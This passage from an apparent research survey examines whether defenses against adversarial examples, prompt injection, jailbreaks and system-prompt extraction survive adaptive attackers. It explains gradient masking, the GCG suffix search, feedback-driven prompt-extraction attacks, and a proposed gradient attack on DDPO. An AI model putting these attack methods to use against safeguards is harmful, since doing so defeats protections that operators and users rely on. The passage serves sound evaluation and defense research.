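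*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a longer study by the same pair, uses an attack that avoids the softmax. The attack minimizes max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0), the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit of t, the wrong class the attacker wants. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. So the result that Papernot and McDaniel had added was correct, but it gave no evidence about other attacks. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to find out why an attack fails, since the cause may be superficial and easy to fix.

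### Gradients that break by design

Distillation is a case of gradient masking that arises in training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defenses whose design spoils the gradient. They examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which come in three types.

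**Shattered gradients** occur when a step in the defense has no derivative or when rounding errors corrupt its derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The bits change only when the value crosses a threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real defense to compute the output, but compute the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function. For bit k of the ten-level thermometer, that function is the ramp min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). If the defense only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, its output is close to its input, so attackers can compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but still good enough over many steps.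 Thermometer encoding had 50 percent accuracy under its developers' own attack and 0 percent under BPDA.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness. One defense enlarges each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions, so a gradient that is right for one draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. It works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

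∇E[f(r(x))] = E[∇f(r(x))],

where r is the random transformation. The developers had dismissed a search over all sizes and positions as "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left 32.8 percent accuracy. Averaging brought this to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. The defense Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short vector z into a picture of a digit. For each input, it searches step by step for the picture G(z) most similar to the input, then classifies that picture instead. An attacker who differentiates through the whole search multiplies a long series of factors, and the product tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can avoid this by searching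 directly for a z whose picture resembles the original image but gets the wrong label. An ideal defense search would return that picture unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through it.

The attack always succeeded against that ideal search. But the real search was imprecise and changed the images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45 percent of the time. They count this defense as partially broken and the other six as completely broken.

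A fixed soft prompt has no thresholds, randomness or loops, so an attacker with the weights can differentiate through it. It could still saturate the output, as defensive distillation did, because a loss of the form −log p(y | [t; x]) keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1.

How could a developer have noticed the problem? A white-box attacker can do everything that a weaker attacker can, and a larger limit includes every alteration that a smaller one allows. Some test results are therefore impossible unless the search is failing, and the 2018 study lists five warning signs:

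- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. When it was combined with adversarial training, its developers measured 80 percent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 percent on adversarial images made for a different model. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30 percent, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues don't claim that their list of signs is complete, so a defense that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

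### Adaptive tests that didn't adapt enough

Developers soon accepted that they should attack their own defenses. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defenses with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests by their developers, and broke all thirteen with well-known techniques. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve language-model defenses, consider testing in that field worse than it was in the image field a decade ago.

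One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't help predict the loss on the next. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. The method had removed the protection that adversarial training gives on its own, because that training only helps if the attack used in it can find adversarial examples.

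Another defense combined several classifiers with an error-correcting code. Its developers reported almost 40 percent accuracy even when an attacker could change every color value by half the scale. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same flat gray, which limits a classifier with ten equally common classes to 10 percent accuracy. The developers nevertheless cited the steep fall in accuracy as the allowed change grew as evidence against gradient masking. Their attacks had failed because a sequence of exponentials and logarithms in the defense magnified rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues removed that sequence, switched to a more stable loss and restarted the attack several times per image. At the usual limit on changes to an image, accuracy dropped from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

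Four years after distillation, saturation reappeared in a defense with a new training loss, which produced logits near 0 for the favored class and near −200 for the others. Dividing the logits by a constant helped the attack only a little. The classifier picks the class whose fixed target vector lies closest to the image's features, so Tramèr and colleagues optimized the distance to each target vector directly. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 0.5 percent.

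Problems with gradients did not explain every failure. A detector called The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits shift, because the logits of adversarial images from standard attacks shift more than those of natural images. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks. But the large shift occurs because standard attacks leave an image either just across the boundary between two classes or with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues searched for an altered image whose logits, averaged over the noise, match those of a natural image from another class. The altered images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them. A soft prompt trained on a fixed list of attack types runs a similar risk because it may learn what those attacks have in common rather than what makes an input hostile.

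Some claims were implausible before anyone ran an attack. One defense for MNIST compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. Its developers reported more than 75 percent accuracy against an attacker who may alter 55 pixels, although altering 25 can be enough to change which digit a person sees. They had not tried an adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, they typically succeeded by altering 14.8 pixels, about as many as without any defense.

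When developers did run adaptive attacks, they often reused one that had broken an earlier defense, or stopped it after too few steps. Others optimized a quantity that can improve without the attack getting any closer to success. Their attacks were more complicated than the ones that worked. One defense, for example, added up four scores, but only one mattered, and attacking that one cut accuracy below 5 percent. Combinations of weak defenses were also not much stronger than their separate parts when *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested them against attacks designed for the combination.

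### Defenses that work on each input

Test-Time Safety Alignment adjusts each prompt's embeddings separately. It has all three obstacles from the 2018 study: a score without a gradient, random noise, and a repeated search. Researchers have built many defenses of this kind for image models, either cleaning each image or adapting the network to it.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine such defenses on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, and running time as a multiple of the model's running time without the defense. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for every defense except the last, where it was 2/255.

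| What the defense does for each image | Running time | Developers' figure | Re-evaluation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Shifts it to lower the classifier's confidence | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Shifts it to raise the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Shifts it until a detector rates it as clean | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
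| Shifts it to restore the structure of natural images | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Shifts it until two edited copies get similar outputs | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Cleans it with the help of a second network | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Adjusts the values inside the classifier | 59× | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Four of the nine defenses made an already robust model slightly less robust. The largest gain in robustness, from zero to 33.7 percent, took 176 times the computation, and the classifier was still far less robust than the robust models that had no such defense.

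The defense in the second row lowers the classifier's confidence and the one in the third row raises it, yet both were reported as improvements. Raising the confidence can't help, because it never changes which class the classifier ranks first. It only flattens the loss so that gradient attacks stall. Croce and colleagues showed this with an attack that uses only the final label. After 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6 percent both with and without the defense.

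AutoAttack, a popular testing tool, inflated some of the other figures because it returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. The developers of the differential-equation layer ran it on the model without the layer and then fed the results to the complete defense, so most of the images they tested were unmodified. Repeating this procedure gave 60.9 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 52.2 percent when Croce and colleagues used the strongest unsuccessful attempts instead of the originals.

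They recommend testing such a defense with attacks made for the model alone, with black-box attacks, and with white-box attacks on the whole system. The first test is the most useful for soft prompts, which also sit on top of a model with its own safety training. If an attack made for the undefended model works just as well on the defended one, the defense has added no protection.

### What adversarial training keeps, and what it costs

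Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their developers' claims. Both are forms of adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every component of δ between −ε and ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration δ that most increases the current network's loss ℓ. PGD searches for this alteration for each batch of training images, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. In the 2018 study, the standard version of this training kept 47 percent accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 limit, while five of the other seven defenses fell to between 0 and 5 percent on their respective tests. The second version, which uses less computation and trains mostly on one-step attacks, kept only 15 percent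 at half that limit, where the standard version keeps more than 70 percent.

Later refinements improved on this. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated the adversarially trained model underlying the confidence-raising defense. It classified 88.0 percent of clean images correctly and 63.7 percent under the strongest attack they ran on it, so an attacker still succeeds on more than a third of images. An ordinary network gets about 95 percent of clean images right, which suggests that adversarial training more than doubles the errors on clean images, from about 5 to 12 percent, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

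Training against attacks that change each color value by at most a set amount also gives only limited robustness to other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels. Running an attack on every training batch takes a lot of computation, and in 2018 researchers still found it difficult on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. The first limitation seems more worrying for language models, because hostile text has no natural counterpart to "at most 8 steps per color value" that would define which attacks to train on.

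### Breaking defenses automatically

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test how well AI agents could attack defenses on their own. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 whose code they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 implementations with cleaner code from a course for people learning to attack defenses. An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within a limit on how much each image can change. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

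In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of agents broke 87 percent of the course exercises and 37 percent of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the real ones, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent. A break means only that the attack beat that particular implementation, which may have had poorly chosen settings.

An earlier round of tests showed where the agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and completed the full attack on 11. It could not attack any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because it kept calling functions that didn't exist there. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, it never found the right fix. So gradient masking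 could still stop an agent in early 2025, although human experts had known how to get around it since 2018.

Newer models have long since overtaken the ones that showed those limits, so the success rates are best read as a minimum. The attempts were already cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense depending on the model. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised new attack algorithms against language models also.

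## What happens when an attacker optimizes against the soft prompt itself?

PGD attacks an image by changing every color value slightly. An attacker can't change text that gradually, because one token can only be swapped for another. GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses the gradient to suggest swaps and then tests them. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG against DefensiveToken with the trained vectors in place, the average attack success rate rose from 1.7 to 48.8 percent.

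### How GCG finds a text

The attacker starts from a harmful request or a planted order and adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens, perhaps 20 of them. They also pick a target, the text they want the reply to start with. The search tries to lower the loss L = −log p(target | input), which falls as the target becomes more likely. Each round has three steps:

1. **Shortlist.** Compute the gradient gᵢ of L with respect to the embedding at each suffix position i. Replacing the current token u with another token v changes the loss by roughly (E_v − E_u) · gᵢ, where E_u and E_v are the two tokens' rows in the embedding table. For each position, keep the few hundred tokens with the lowest estimates.
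2. **Trial swaps.** Make a few hundred copies of the suffix, each with one swap drawn at random from the shortlists, and run the model on every copy to measure the actual loss.
3. **Keep the best.** Continue with the copy that has the lowest loss.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about two million single-token swaps. The gradient gives an estimate of how each swap would change the loss, so the model has to run on only a few hundred of them. Those runs are needed to reject bad swaps, because the loss doesn't change linearly between token embeddings and the estimates are therefore crude. AutoPrompt, a similar earlier method, was limited to swaps at one position at a time, and Obidov and colleagues attribute GCG's higher success rates to searching all positions together.

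A soft-prompt defense changes this procedure very little. The loss becomes −log p(target | [t; x; a]), where x now includes the planted order and a is the suffix. The attacker keeps the soft prompt t fixed and computes gradients only for the suffix, as before. In these models, each position takes in information only from earlier positions, so vectors at the very front have the same internal states whatever text follows. An attacker can compute those states once and reuse them in every trial. If the vectors instead come after a secret system prompt, as in AREA, their internal states depend on that prompt, and an attacker who has the vectors but not the prompt can't compute them exactly.

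Saturation, which stalled early attacks on distilled image classifiers, is also less of an obstacle to GCG. The derivative of −log p with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1. If the defense makes the target extremely unlikely, p is close to 0 and the derivative is close to −1, so the gradient at the output is still large. It could shrink as it passes back through the model, for instance if t drew almost all of the attention away from the attacker's text.

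### Five vectors against GCG

In the 208 cases of their "Hacked!" test, Chen and colleagues placed a suffix after the planted order and optimized it to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked". The attacker had white-box access but could input only text. They knew the embeddings of the five defensive vectors and ran the gradients through them. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

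| Model | GCG, no defense | Static attacks, five vectors | GCG, five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 0.5 | 24.6 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 1.0 | 73.6 |
| Average | 95.2 | 1.7 | 48.8 |

With the vectors, the attack succeeds about half as often as on an undefended model, but the static test greatly overstated their protection. On Qwen2.5, hand-written injections got past the vectors in 2 of the 208 cases, while GCG got past them in 153. Qwen2.5 also looked better protected than Falcon3 under static attacks, but it was the worst protected of the four models under GCG.

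The result also bears on the conjecture by Ostermann and colleagues that control through parameters beats control through text. The defender in this test made full use of the freedom to choose any vector. On Llama 3.1, the absolute values of the numbers in a defensive vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with an average of 34 and a maximum of 47 for tokens in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no written prompt could do the same job, and they are probably right. But an attacker who could only type still succeeded in a quarter of the cases on that model, and in about half across all four models. Being able to choose any vector evidently gives a defender an advantage over one who has to write a prompt, but not necessarily over the attacker.

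### Fine-tuning and written prompts under the same attack

Chen and colleagues also ran GCG on six other defenses. Three add ordinary text. Reminder adds an instruction not to follow instructions in the data, Sandwich repeats the user's task after the data, and TextGrad uses a language model to rewrite a defensive prompt over 150 rounds of feedback. The other three fine-tune the model with the StruQ or SecAlign loss, changing either all the weights ("full") or a small add-on to them ("LoRA"). The ASRs below are for GCG, and the last column is the average win rate on ordinary requests, all in percent.

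| Defense | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Falcon3 | Qwen2.5 | Average ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 29.8 |
| Reminder | 96.6 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 27.4 |
| Sandwich | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 29.9 |
| TextGrad | 31.6 | 92.8 | 70.8 | 82.6 | 69.5 | 21.4 |
| DefensiveToken | 37.5 | 24.6 | 59.4 | 73.6 | 48.8 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.8 | 10.1 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
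| StruQ, full | 2.9 | 17.3 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 1.9 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 64.9 | 37.4 | 28.7 |

On the two Llama models, fine-tuning resists the attack far better than the soft prompt. On Llama 3, for example, GCG succeeded against the soft prompt in 37.5 percent of cases and against the fine-tuned models in less than 5 percent. The two defenses perform almost equally under static attacks, so this large gap appears only when the attacker optimizes.

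Falcon3 is the exception, because there the five vectors failed less often than both LoRA versions (59.4 percent against 73.1 and 81.7). Full fine-tuning lowered the failure rate further, to 48.8 percent, but it cut the model's win rate from 30.7 to 25.3 percent, and from 50.5 to 31.3 percent on a second set of requests. With the vectors, the win rates were 29.2 and 48.3 percent. A developer using Falcon3 could reasonably prefer the soft prompt, although it still fails more than half the time.

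A written prompt beat the soft prompt only once. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded against TextGrad's prompt 31.6 percent of the time, 6 points less than against the soft prompt, but with 208 cases that gap could be chance. TextGrad's prompt also cut Llama 3's win rate on the second set of requests from 50.0 to 1.1 percent, so the model had nearly stopped giving useful answers. On the other three models, GCG succeeded against TextGrad's prompts 71 to 93 percent of the time.

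The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of defense. Optimized attacks succeeded in at least 46 percent of cases against every defense on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, but in no more than about 17 percent against any fine-tuned Llama. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Static attacks could not have revealed it, because their ASR on these 208 cases was below 2 percent for every fine-tuned model. The ASR against SecAlign on Falcon3 rose from 0.5 percent under static attacks to 81.7 percent under GCG.

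This also casts doubt on how the developers designed the vectors. They chose the number of vectors, the learning rate and the loss by comparing win rates and static ASRs. On Falcon3, the static ASR was 70.2 percent with one vector, 4.8 percent with five and 0.5 percent with twenty, and they settled on five for all models. Nobody knows whether twenty would have done better against GCG. They also rejected the SecAlign loss for the vectors because it lowered the win rate, but with five vectors on Llama 3.1, the win rate was only 1.7 points lower than with the StruQ loss. On fine-tuned versions of that model, GCG's ASR was 1.0 percent with the SecAlign loss and at least 10.1 percent with the StruQ loss. The SecAlign loss may have been worth the lower win rate for the vectors too, but they report no GCG result for vectors trained with it.

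### How hard did the attacker try?

In the TextGrad row, GCG succeeded less often than hand-written injections on two models, with 70.8 versus 97.1 percent on Falcon3 and 82.6 versus 97.6 percent on Qwen2.5. This is a known warning sign from work on image defenses, because a well-run white-box attack should never do worse than a weaker one. GCG probably did worse because its search started from a less persuasive injection. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the GCG suffix follows the bare order. The hand-written injections wrap the order in text that makes it more persuasive, and their figures are for the best of three such wrappings. A GCG search that started from the best wrapping would presumably have scored higher against TextGrad, and perhaps against the soft prompt too.

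They also don't state how many rounds GCG ran or how long the suffix was. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether GCG had stopped making progress in the cases where it failed or was still improving when the run ended. The 48.8 percent is therefore best read as a lower limit on what an attacker with the vectors could do in this test.

GCG is also just one algorithm. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a later model from the SecAlign line, and on other tasks a single attempt succeeded 87 percent of the time. None of the eight defenses it attacked was a soft prompt, but a low score against GCG doesn't guarantee a low score against other attacks.

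Other features of the test made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The attacker only had to make the reply start with one particular word. Getting an assistant to forward an email requires a longer and more exact output, with the right tool and the right address. The attacker also tailored each suffix to one known user request and one known document, whereas a person who plants text on a web page usually has to write it before knowing what the visitor will ask. A single suffix that works for many requests would be a more realistic threat, but Chen and colleagues didn't search for one.

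The test covered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and left out the harder and larger test sets. The low ASRs on TaskTracker and InjecAgent, and the similar results from repeated training runs, therefore apply only to injections written in advance.

### Attacking a defense that hides a secret

An adaptive attacker needs some sign of success to decide which attempts to build on. A jailbreaker can check whether the reply contains the forbidden answer, but someone who tries to steal a system prompt and gets a plausible set of instructions can't be sure that the model didn't make them up.

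Yang and colleagues tested AREA in several ways on Llama 3.1 8B. They first had GPT-5.4 write four kinds of queries, 30 of each, all aimed at some part of the defense. Leakage is again scored from 1 to 10.

- **Semantic collision.** The query resembles the defensive sentence in meaning, so that it competes for the model's attention. Leakage was 7.54 without a defense and 1.17 with AREA.
- **Long-prefix distraction.** A long harmless text comes before the request. Leakage went from 6.93 to 1.22.
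- **Encoded leakage.** The query asks for the prompt in a code such as Morse, and GPT-4.1 decodes the reply before scoring. Leakage went from 6.09 to 1.00.
- **Refusal evasion.** The query forbids the model to open with its fixed refusal phrase. Leakage went from 6.29 to 1.34.

The last result is useful because AREA's training rewards that exact phrase, and the defense evidently doesn't collapse when the attacker forbids it. But the four scores together are suspiciously good. The main experiment's prepared attacks, which were written without knowledge of AREA, had an average leakage of 1.40 on the same model, and every kind of tailored query did worse. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in image defenses, whose developers often wrote adaptive attacks that were too weak to be informative.

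A stronger test used feedback. GPT-4.1 read earlier queries and the replies to them, then wrote five new queries per round for up to 100 rounds, or 500 queries in all. The best ones became the basis for the next round. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the best:

1. **Known prompts.** The attacker practices on ten system prompts that they can read, measures how much of each one leaks, and then sends the best queries to ten unfamiliar applications. The queries extracted almost everything from the practice prompts, but worked much less well on new prompts protected by AREA.
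2. **Replies only.** A judge model looks at each reply and guesses how likely it is to contain real hidden instructions. With AREA, leakage rose slightly over the rounds but stayed well below that of the undefended model. The guesses were unreliable, and a higher score from the judge didn't always mean that more had leaked.
3. **An oracle.** The queries and replies are those of the replies-only attack, but someone who knows the real prompt picks the reply that reveals the most.

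AREA did much worse against attacks that used the oracle. Yang and colleagues also measure semantic similarity, or how close a reply is in meaning to the real prompt. Under prepared attacks, it was 0.13 with AREA and 0.68 with the defensive sentence alone. With the oracle, similarity under AREA climbed to about 0.67 after 90 rounds. Comparing this with 0.68 is a little unfair to AREA, because 0.67 is the best of many attempts and 0.68 is an average over single ones. Still, a few hundred queries were enough to produce replies about as close in meaning to the real prompt as those the defensive sentence alone usually let through.

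The leakage score rose less because most of these replies paraphrased or summarized the prompt instead of repeating it word for word. How much that matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone stealing a password needs the exact text, but a competitor who wants to copy a cooking app may need only a good summary of its instructions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither score measures how useful a leak would be to an attacker.

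They call the oracle an upper bound that no real attacker can reach, since selecting the revealing reply this way requires the very prompt that the attacker is looking for. But the attacker in the replies-only test had already received the revealing reply and only failed to recognize it. Yang and colleagues often had no access to the real prompts in their survey of 1,200 commercial applications, so they sent each query ten times. If the suspected prompt appeared with consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies, they treated it as a candidate, and two researchers then checked it. An attacker can also repeat queries, which helps because a model is less likely to invent the same instructions seven times. A patient attacker would probably do better than the replies-only test suggests and worse than the oracle.

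Lowering the weight of AREA's utility term in training from 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6 is a partial remedy. It brought leakage under the oracle back down, but gave ordinary answers less protection. Yang and colleagues also chose those values after seeing the results of this attack, and a new attacker could adapt to the new setting.

#### The gradient attack on AREA

An appendix reports a GCG attack on AREA with a 20-token suffix and default settings. AREA reduced leakage from 8.02 to 2.39 and semantic similarity from 0.76 to 0.27, compared with no defense. Both AREA figures are higher than under prepared attacks, so optimization helped the attacker, but far less than it did against DefensiveToken.

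Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AREA's vectors can take any value, while the attacker has to search among whole tokens. This is unconvincing as a main reason, because the defender had the same advantage in the DefensiveToken test and lost half of the cases. The second, more persuasive explanation is that the attacker didn't know the real system prompt and used a stand-in from a public collection, so the suffix was optimized for a somewhat different input.

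The attacker in this test has the model's weights and knows the defensive sentence and the method for generating the soft prompt, but Yang and colleagues don't say that the attacker has the trained vectors. Knowing the method doesn't reveal them, because AREA trains a separate soft prompt for every system prompt. The result is therefore encouraging for a company that can keep both the system prompt and the vectors secret. It doesn't show what happens if the vectors leak, and it isn't comparable with the DefensiveToken figures, where the attacker had everything.

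#### Prompts that exist only as vectors

The replies-only test also covered PromptObfuscation and SysVec, the two defenses that replace the system prompt with trained vectors. They leaked less than AREA, but they had already shown much lower answer quality. The test was independent, since Yang and colleagues developed neither defense, but its attackers could only send queries. Someone who obtained the vectors could attack them directly, for instance by searching for a text that makes the model behave as the vectors do, and a test with queries can't rule out that such an attack would work.

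### Who attacked the trained vectors?

The next table sorts the published tests by what the attacker could respond to. A defense can appear more than once.

| Defense | Tested by | Attack | Did the attack adapt to the trained defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefensiveToken | Chen and colleagues | GCG with the vectors in place | Yes, through gradients |
| AREA | Yang and colleagues | Queries rewritten after each round of replies | Yes, through replies |
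| AREA | Yang and colleagues | GCG with a stand-in system prompt | In part: the attacker knew the method |
| PromptObfuscation, SysVec | Yang and colleagues | Queries rewritten after each round of replies | Yes, through replies |
| DRO | Zheng and colleagues | GCG suffixes made for undefended Llama 2 | No |
| DDPO, and DRO again | Obidov and colleagues | Nine types of jailbreak | Not reported |
| Defensive vectors for small models | Fuziwara Filho and colleagues | Translated injections | No |
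| Safety Operator | Dherin and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | No |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Saglam and Kalogerias | Prompts from a public collection | No |

Only the test of DefensiveToken clearly gave the attacker the trained vectors.

The GCG jailbreak test of DRO was weaker than it sounds, because Zheng and colleagues used ready-made suffixes that hardly worked even without a defense. The suffixes raised average compliance by less than 5 points over plain requests, and on Llama 2 itself from 0 to 2 percent. DRO's low compliance rate in this test therefore mainly confirms that it makes models refuse harmful requests, which the test without suffixes had already shown.

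In the same experiment, Llama 2 complied with 27 percent of the requests with suffixes when it used the rival soft prompt that Zheng and colleagues had trained on the text of answers, against 2 percent with no safety prompt. CodeLlama, another model with extensive safety training, went from 7 to 13 percent. So a learned soft prompt can make a resistant model more vulnerable, even to suffixes that nobody designed for that prompt. A developer who tests the soft prompt only on weakly protected models, where it helped on average, would miss this.

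Of all the jailbreak defenses here, DDPO has the best results against static attacks and the least evidence about adaptive attackers. Its threat model allows white-box attacks, but Obidov and colleagues don't report running any with DDPO switched on. One of the nine attack types, PAIR, has a language model revise a jailbreak after each reply. It would count as adaptive if it was run against the defended model, but they don't say which model it queried. Some of the attacks were also weak. For example, the prompts labeled GCG succeeded against undefended Llama 3 only 7 percent of the time.

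An attacker could run a gradient attack on DDPO, because the defensive vector comes from a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and a smooth activation function, which gradients pass through easily. The network's only input is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer. An attacker could run GCG on the complete system to search for a suffix that makes this hidden state resemble that of a harmless prompt while the model still gives the harmful answer. These two aims might conflict, since the later layers need information about the request to answer it. But those layers can also draw on the hidden states of all the other tokens, which the small network doesn't receive. Attacks of this kind defeated image detectors that relied on one telltale quantity, such as the one in The Odds Are Odd. Until someone tries such an attack on DDPO, an ASR near zero is little evidence of how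 well it resists an attacker who knows the defense.

Such tests are rare or small partly because they take so much compute. GCG has to run the model hundreds of times per round for every case, whereas a static attack needs a single run. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would take too much compute. Those 40 come from cases selected as vulnerable, which may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of attack.

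The obstacle is modest, though, for a soft prompt of five published vectors. The open models that DefensiveToken protects are small, and anyone with the vectors can repeat the experiment with more rounds, better starting texts or another algorithm. A brief search found no adaptive tests of DefensiveToken except its developers' own.

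## Does a low attack success rate show robustness or a failed search?

On Llama 3.1, GCG failed to get past the five defensive vectors in about three quarters of the 208 cases. The attack success rate doesn't show whether no suffix would have worked in those cases or GCG just didn't find one.

*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning defense of the same name, tested PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attacker, on several models and defenses. For most combinations, PISmith's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results rather than presenting them as a success, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

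### How a search can miss a text that exists

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) measured how often text attacks find a solution that the testers already know. The testers put up to a million random token sequences in front of a fixed text, recorded which token GPT-2, an early language model, produced next, and chose a rare one as the target, so at least one sequence was certain to work. ARCA, a token-swapping attack that predates GCG, found a working sequence in 11.1 percent of the tests, and another attack, GBDA, did so in 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA succeeded in only 30.6 percent and GBDA in 9.5 percent.

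GCG has a related weakness. When it estimates how swapping token u for token v will change the loss, it uses only the first term of

g · d + ½ dᵀHd + …,

where d is the step from u's embedding to v's, g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives. The second term grows with the square of the distance, and while an attack on an image can take tiny steps to keep it small, a token swap has to jump all the way to another token's embedding. Suppose the loss on the line from u to v is 5 − s + 2s², with s going from 0 at u to 1 at v. The slope at u is −1, so GCG expects the loss to fall from 5 to 4, but it rises to 6.

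*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another problem with the estimate, which mixes direction with distance. A token at distance 1 in the best direction scores 1 (in units of the gradient's length). A token at distance 3 but 60 degrees off that direction scores 1.5 and ranks higher, even though the term the estimate neglects could be nine times as large. *ADAPT* (2026) checked the ranking on a different task, where the goal was to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over GCG's ranking.

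These difficulties exist with or without a defense. An attacker can compute gradients through a fixed soft prompt, but the loss can still be so flat that none of the token swaps GCG tries makes the target noticeably more likely. Even a correct gradient can poorly predict the effect of swapping a whole token.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, measured how much the gradient helps GCG. They ran the attack on 50 cases of the "Hacked!" test from the original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, the two fine-tuning defenses, for 500 rounds with a 20-token suffix and 512 trial swaps per round. Then they repeated the search, shortlisting 256 random tokens for each position instead of the 256 that the gradient favored. On average, the two searches reached almost the same loss. In single runs one often did far better than the other, but averaging over several random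 starts shrank these differences, so the starting suffix seems to have mattered more than the gradient. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) raises the same suspicion about attacks on models that use tools.

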